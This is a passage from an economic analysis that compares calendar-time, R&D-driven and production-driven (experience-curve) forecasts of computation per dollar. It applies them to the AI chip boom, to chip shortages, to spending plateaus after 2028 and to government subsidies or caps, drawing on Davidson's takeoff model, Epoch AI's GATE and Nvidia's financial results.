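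Each forecast depends on assumptions that are easy to change. The exponent of 4.17 is based on the assumption that production caused all past progress. If production had caused half of it and time the other half, H would rise 7.6-fold instead of 16-fold. If λ is 0.14, as in *GATE*, and the long-run return stays at 5, the R&D rule's forecast falls from 5.3-fold to 3.7-fold, which is hard to distinguish from the calendar-time forecast.

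Davidson worries that his model is too conservative because its research budgets grow faster after AI's value becomes clear but never jump. If the research budget doubled immediately and then grew 5% a year again, H would rise 9.5-fold in five years with λ at 1. The yearly budget would end up only a little higher than with 17% growth, but companies would do much more research in the early years.

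### Counting only AI accelerators

The production forecast above counts spending on every kind of chip. A modeller who thinks that only AI accelerators provide relevant experience needs a different exponent, and the sales data from Epoch AI are detailed enough to estimate one. Buyers spent $355 billion on the accelerators in the data between 2023 and 2025, and H was 2.54 times as high in the last quarter as in the first. If experience explains the whole rise,

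exponent = ln(2.54) / ln(final cumulative spending / initial cumulative spending).

The data don't include spending before 2023. Davidson put the AI chip market at roughly $20 billion a year, so a total of $20 billion to $100 billion before then is plausible. If we assume $50 billion, cumulative spending rose from $54 billion at the end of the first quarter of 2023 to $405 billion at the end of 2025. The exponent is then 0.93/2.02 = 0.46, about a ninth of the exponent for all chips.

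The table applies each exponent to five more years, starting from accelerator spending of $240 billion a year, the rate in late 2025. The last row repeats the earlier calculation for all chips.

| Experience counted | Exponent | H if spending grows 6% a year | H if spending grows 40% a year | Gain from the surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators, $20 billion before 2023 | 0.34 | 1.7 times | 2.3 times | 1.3-fold |
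| Accelerators, $50 billion before 2023 | 0.46 | 2.0 times | 3.0 times | 1.5-fold |
| Accelerators, $100 billion before 2023 | 0.63 | 2.4 times | 4.1 times | 1.7-fold |
| All chips | 4.17 | 3.5 times | 16 times | 4.7-fold |

The accelerator exponents are low because spending on accelerators grew enormously while H rose only 2.5-fold, which implies a small rise in H for each doubling of spending. Over the longer history of all chips, spending grew slowly and H grew fast, so the implied rise per doubling is much larger. Applying the exponent of 4.17 to accelerator spending would give an absurd 18,000-fold rise in H over five years.

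The choice affects whether 40% growth counts as a surge. It would be a very sharp acceleration for the chip industry as a whole but a slowdown for accelerators, and in all three accelerator rows H would grow more slowly than it did from 2023 to 2025.

### Price and cost in a shortage

The calculations so far assume that factories can make as many chips as buyers order without raising prices. In the surge, yearly spending on chips rises 7.4-fold. Starting from the $550 billion of semiconductor revenue in the *Takeoff speeds report*, it would reach about $4 trillion, and factories might not keep up.

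Davidson guesses that the number of chips made could grow about 22% a year in a world trying hard to expand production. He averaged ranges from three comparisons: TSMC's revenue, which had grown 14% to 29% a year; wartime munitions output, which had mostly grown 20% to 45%; and the time it takes to build a chip factory. Growth above 40% would surprise him, because production would then double in less than 21 months. He calls all his numbers in this part of the report wild guesses.

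Because supply limits computation in his scenario, Davidson interprets "dollars spent on FLOP" as the number of chips and "FLOP per dollar" as FLOP per chip. He leaves out the price increases that scarcity would cause. His total for computation is still right, because multiplying the number of chips by FLOP per chip doesn't require a price. But a modeller who combines his FLOP per chip with a real budget will get the wrong total.

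Suppose spending grows 40% a year for five years but the number of chips grows only 22%. The average price of a chip then rises 18% a year and ends up 2.46 times as high. Dividing by that factor converts FLOP per chip into FLOP per dollar:

| Rule | FLOP per chip after 5 years | FLOP per dollar after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar-time | 3.5 times | 1.4 times |
| R&D | 5.3 times | 2.1 times |
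| Production (all chips) | 6.2 times | 2.5 times |

The production forecast drops from 16-fold to 6.2-fold before any price adjustment, because paying more for a chip doesn't give its maker more experience. Under the R&D rule, yearly purchases of computation rise 16-fold. Multiplying the 7.4-fold rise in spending by the 5.3-fold rise in FLOP per chip would give 39-fold, about two and a half times the correct figure.

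Prices could fall again once new factories opened. Measured H would then rise quickly even if chips stopped improving, and someone who fitted a trend to those years would mistake the end of the shortage for technical progress.

*GATE* handles scarcity differently. Buying more chips never raises H in the model, but each unit of computing capacity costs more when investors expand the stock quickly. Let x be the capacity added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. Relative to the price of a small order, the average price is

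[(1 + a·x)^χ − 1] / (χ·a·x)

The parameter a, which defaults to 2 years, reflects how long the industry needs to expand. Epoch AI based it on 635 factory projects, which typically took 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production. The exponent χ (chi) sets how steeply costs rise with the pace of expansion. Its default is 4, compared with 2 for ordinary capital.

| Capacity added in a year, as a share of the stock | Average price relative to a small order |
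|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 times |
| 30% | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 3.8 times |
| 100% | 10 times |

*GATE* writes off 30% of the stock each year, and replacing just that 30% costs 2.3 times as much as it would at the small-order price. If investors spend enough each year to replace the whole stock at small-order prices, doubling their budget buys only 41% more new capacity.

A surge therefore makes computation more expensive in *GATE*, at least at first, but cheaper under the production rule. Both could be right at different times, because the extra cost in *GATE* depends on the current pace of expansion and disappears when expansion slows, while the cost reductions under the production rule are permanent.

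*GATE* appears to make an error when illustrating the formula. It states that, with quadratic costs and a one-year timescale, an investor who spends the value of the whole stock in a year loses around 70% of the money to adjustment costs. The formula gives a loss of 27%, with the other 73% becoming new capacity.

*GATE*'s default costs also look too high for recent years. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has since grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the stock of AI chips grew 2.5-fold a year, the average price under *GATE*'s formula would be about 14 times the small-order price. Yet the price of an H100 fell between 2023 and 2025.

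One likely reason is that AI chips could take over existing factory capacity. A commenter on Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that AI used only 5% to 10% of TSMC's most advanced production and was still absorbing spare capacity. *GATE*'s steep costs may become more realistic once AI companies need new factories.

Waiting for chips may also have reduced how much computation buyers got for their money. Nvidia's chief executive described cloud GPUs as sold out when the company published its results for the quarter to October 2025 (Nvidia, 2025). If H grows 40% a year, a buyer who pays today's price but receives the chip a year late gets about 29% less computation than the same money would buy at the time of delivery. Epoch AI's price series doesn't account for this delay.

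### Where the boom's money has gone

Nvidia's sales have grown faster than chip spending does in the surge scenario. Its quarterly revenue rose from $35.1 billion in late 2024 to $57.0 billion a year later. By October 2026 it had doubled to $115.8 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

Research spending has probably not kept pace with sales. Nvidia's operating expenses, which include research, rose 36% between the quarters ending in October 2024 and October 2025, while revenue rose 62%. Operating expenses fell from 12.2% of revenue to 10.2%. Research could have kept its share of revenue only if its share of operating expenses had risen by about a fifth, which is possible but would have required Nvidia to hold down its other operating expenses while sales boomed.

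Much of the extra money went to shareholders instead. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia spent $28.1 billion on share repurchases and dividends in the quarter to October 2026. That is almost five times its total operating expenses in the same quarter of 2025.

To tell the production rule from the R&D rule, economists need the share of sales that companies spend on research to fall, since the two rules are equivalent when that share is fixed. Faster growth in computing power per dollar (H) would then support the production rule if the speedup is in line with sales, and the R&D rule if it is in line only with research spending.

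If modellers count the whole industry, the effects expected so far are too small to detect. With $550 billion of yearly revenue and 6% growth, cumulative spending on chips would have been about $9 trillion when the boom began and $11 trillion by the end of 2025. Even if all $355 billion spent on accelerators was additional, it would have raised the total by only 3%. With an exponent of 4.17, the production rule then implies that the boom raised H by about 14%.

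The R&D rule implies an even smaller effect from Nvidia's growth. Its annualized operating expenses rose by $6.2 billion between late 2024 and late 2025. Davidson's model starts with industry research spending of about $80 billion a year, which implies a cumulative total of $1.6 trillion if spending has been growing 5% a year. Even if the whole $6.2 billion went to research, one year of that extra spending would add only 0.4% to the total and about 2% to H. Other companies have presumably raised their budgets too, but the effect would be small even if the combined increase were much larger.

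Random variation has a standard error of about 40% over three years, which is far larger than either effect. H's continuous growth rate rose from 28% a year in the older GPU data to 40% since 2023, a difference that adds up to 36% over three years. That is less than one standard error, and some of it may come from the different ways of measuring H.

The timing within the boom doesn't favour any rule either. If buyers had spent $50 billion on accelerators before 2023, cumulative spending doubled about 1.4 times between early 2023 and mid-2024, and H barely rose. Spending then doubled about 1.5 more times by the end of 2025, and H rose 2.4-fold. A smooth experience curve should have produced similar gains in both periods. The calendar-time rule doesn't predict the uneven gains either, nor does an R&D rule with steadily growing research.

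### Why it is too early to judge

The jump in H came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Nvidia must have done much of the design work on them before the boom's revenue arrived. Any research funded by that revenue will mostly affect later chips.

The R&D rule responds slowly to a surge in demand, and a delay between research and better chips reaching customers slows it further. In the surge scenario with no delay, the rule puts H 15% above the calendar-time forecast after three years. If research takes two years to reach customers, the difference after three years is less than 2%.

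Chip factories also respond slowly to changes in demand. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that significantly upgrading one takes about two years, so a decision in 2025 to add capacity would start to affect production in 2027.

Long-term orders could provide earlier evidence. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Nvidia attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts and expects to take delivery of $203 billion of the total in its next fiscal year.

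Memory makers now have reason to invest in research and new equipment before they produce the extra chips. Expected sales also prompted research at the chemical company that Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen studied. If memory costs fall soon after the contracts are signed, expected demand explains the drop better than experience does. If they fall only as deliveries accumulate, experience becomes more plausible. Researchers would need cost data for this test, because prices could rise in a shortage even while costs fell.

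Nvidia's gross margin has barely changed, at 74.6% in late 2024, 73.4% in late 2025 and 74.8% in late 2026, so it hasn't used the shortage to raise prices much faster than its costs. But Mint reports that Nvidia expects a margin of 71% to 72% in the following quarter. Production costs would then take up about 28.5 cents of each dollar of sales instead of 25.2 cents, a rise of 13%. More expensive memory or the early production costs of a new chip generation could explain this. If Nvidia kept its prices the same, H wouldn't change. If it raised prices enough to protect its margin, H would fall by about 12%.

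The boom should be more informative from now on, because AI chips are no longer a small part of the industry. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion in that quarter, or $520 billion at a yearly rate. Davidson put the entire semiconductor industry's revenue at $550 billion. If nearly all of Nvidia's revenue is additional spending on chips, the production rule with an exponent of 4.17 predicts that H will grow about 17 percentage points a year faster than before. Over four years, this would add up to about 1.5 standard errors, which is suggestive but not decisive.

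### If spending on AI chips stops growing

Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* considers what happens when AI companies can no longer increase their budgets. The computing power of the largest training systems has been growing about 3.55-fold a year, mostly because companies spend more. At that rate, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thinks the 2030 figure is unlikely unless AI has become a huge commercial success by then.

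Once budgets stop growing, all further growth has to come from cheaper computation. Nesov assumes H will keep growing 1.4-fold a year, based on the historical trend. The largest systems would gain about 2,000-fold in computing power from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold gain would take until about 2050.

In the discussion that followed, one participant asked why H should keep growing that fast. Chip companies have needed more and more research to maintain the trend. If spending on chips stops growing, their research budgets will stop growing too, and efficiency gains might fall to nearly zero.

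The reply was that the trend is a starting point to adjust, not a confident prediction. Moore's law kept going for decades even though people could rarely predict what would sustain it next. The recent boom might also still lead to gains, since improvements in chipmaking take many years.

Another participant expected computing power per dollar to grow about 1.4-fold a year until 2045, with 1.25-fold coming from more computation per unit of chip area and about 1.1-fold from cheaper chip area. The sceptic answered that past gains per unit of area came mainly from denser transistors, which depended on growing research budgets, but accepted that sales of phone chips might pay for enough research.

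The rules let us check both positions. In the table, H initially grows 1.4-fold a year, and spending then stays constant for 22.6 years, the time H would take to grow 2,000-fold at its initial rate. For the R&D rule, research spending stays constant and λ/φ is 5. The table ignores any physical ceiling on H.

| Rule | Rise in H over 22.6 years | Yearly growth at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar-time | 2,000-fold | 1.40-fold |
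| R&D, λ = 0.14 | 1,000-fold | 1.32-fold |
| R&D, λ = 1 | 100-fold | 1.14-fold |
| Production, exponent 4.17 | 76-fold | 1.13-fold |
| Production, exponent 0.46 | 4-fold | 1.02-fold |

Under the R&D rule, progress continues but slows considerably if research spending stays constant. With λ at 1, the growth rate of H takes about 15 years to halve, and a 2,000-fold gain would take 53 years instead of 22.6. Gains would fall to nearly zero only if companies cut research drastically. They might cut it substantially in a prolonged slump, and halving it would immediately halve the growth rate.

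With λ at 0.14, H stays close to the historical trend for two decades even though research has stopped growing. Two people could therefore accept the R&D rule and still disagree about how much progress slows when research stops growing.

In the table, only the production rule with experience limited to accelerators produces the sceptic's result. Most accelerator spending has occurred in the past few years, so cumulative spending is small compared with yearly spending. When yearly spending stops growing, the time needed to double the total quickly lengthens, and the low exponent means each doubling brings little gain.

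Counting all chips can lead to the opposite conclusion, because a boom may leave spending and research at a permanently higher level. That is much better for progress than a return to the old level. Suppose the surge ends after five years, and spending and research then stay at that higher level for ten years. Under the R&D rule with λ at 1, H's growth falls from 42% to 23% a year, remaining near the old rate of 25% for most of the decade. Under the production rule for all chips, it falls from 94% to 29%.

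Shrinking profit margins could hide a slowdown for a while. One participant in the discussion predicted that H would improve unusually fast until 2030, partly because Nvidia would lose most of its margins, which would cut the cost of data centres that use its chips by 30% to 60%. Nesov answered that even a 60% cut, which would happen only once, is worth less than three years of progress at 1.4-fold a year.

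Factories could make more chips each year even if AI companies' spending stayed constant. One commenter estimated that the area of AI chips produced might keep growing 1.3-fold a year while performance per unit of area grew 1.2-fold, for a combined 1.56-fold growth in computation. Nesov reached about the same total from 1.1-fold growth in spending and 1.4-fold growth in H.

### Subsidies and caps

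Suppose a government hopes to make computation cheaper for everyone and pays for $500 billion of extra chips over five years, which factories can supply without raising prices. The table starts from cumulative spending of $10 trillion on chips and $1.6 trillion on research.

| Rule | Effect on H after five years |
|---|---|
| Calendar-time | None |
| Production, all chips | 16% higher |
| Production, accelerators alone | 5% to 12% higher |
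| R&D, λ = 1, if sellers spend 10% of the money on research | 13% higher |
| R&D, if sellers spend none of it on research | None |

The range for accelerators depends on how fast the market would have grown anyway. At 40% a year, $500 billion is a small addition and raises H by only 5%, compared with 12% at 6% a year. The production and R&D rules give similar results here, so a government considering only a chip subsidy may not need to know which of them is true, but it does need to know whether both are wrong.

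The rules' predictions differ much more when the government pays for research directly. If it spent the $500 billion on hardware research, H would be three times as high under the R&D rule with λ at 1, but only 14% higher with λ at 0.14. The production rule predicts no effect. For a government deciding how to divide money between chips and laboratories, knowing λ is therefore more useful than knowing whether production or research drives H.

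Shortages weaken the case for a chip subsidy under every rule. If factories are at full capacity, the subsidy mostly raises prices, and the extra revenue goes to Nvidia, TSMC or memory makers. That money can still speed up progress if the companies invest it in research or new factories, but judging by Nvidia's recent payouts, a large part could go to shareholders instead.

A cap on chip purchases has the opposite effects. Suppose governments hold yearly spending on AI accelerators constant for five years, when it would otherwise have grown 40% a year. Under the calendar-time rule, H, the amount of computation a dollar buys, still rises 3.5-fold, so companies that saved their money can catch up quickly when the cap ends. Under the production rule for accelerators, with an exponent of 0.46, H rises only 1.9-fold, compared with 3.0-fold without the cap, so the cap continues to limit computation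 after governments lift it.

Under the R&D rule, the effect depends on whether the cap also holds back research. With λ at 1, H rises 3.1-fold if research spending stays constant along with purchases, compared with 5.3-fold if research spending grows 17% a year. If companies keep increasing their research budgets because they expect governments to lift the cap, H could rise as fast as it would have without one. To slow hardware progress as well as purchases, a government would then have to limit research too.

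A cap in one country could also make chips cheaper for buyers elsewhere while the shortage lasted. In *GATE*, cutting the capacity that investors add each year from 50% to 30% of the stock lowers the average price by almost 40%. Under the production rule, foreign buyers would later pay more than they would have without the cap, because manufacturers would have gained less experience.
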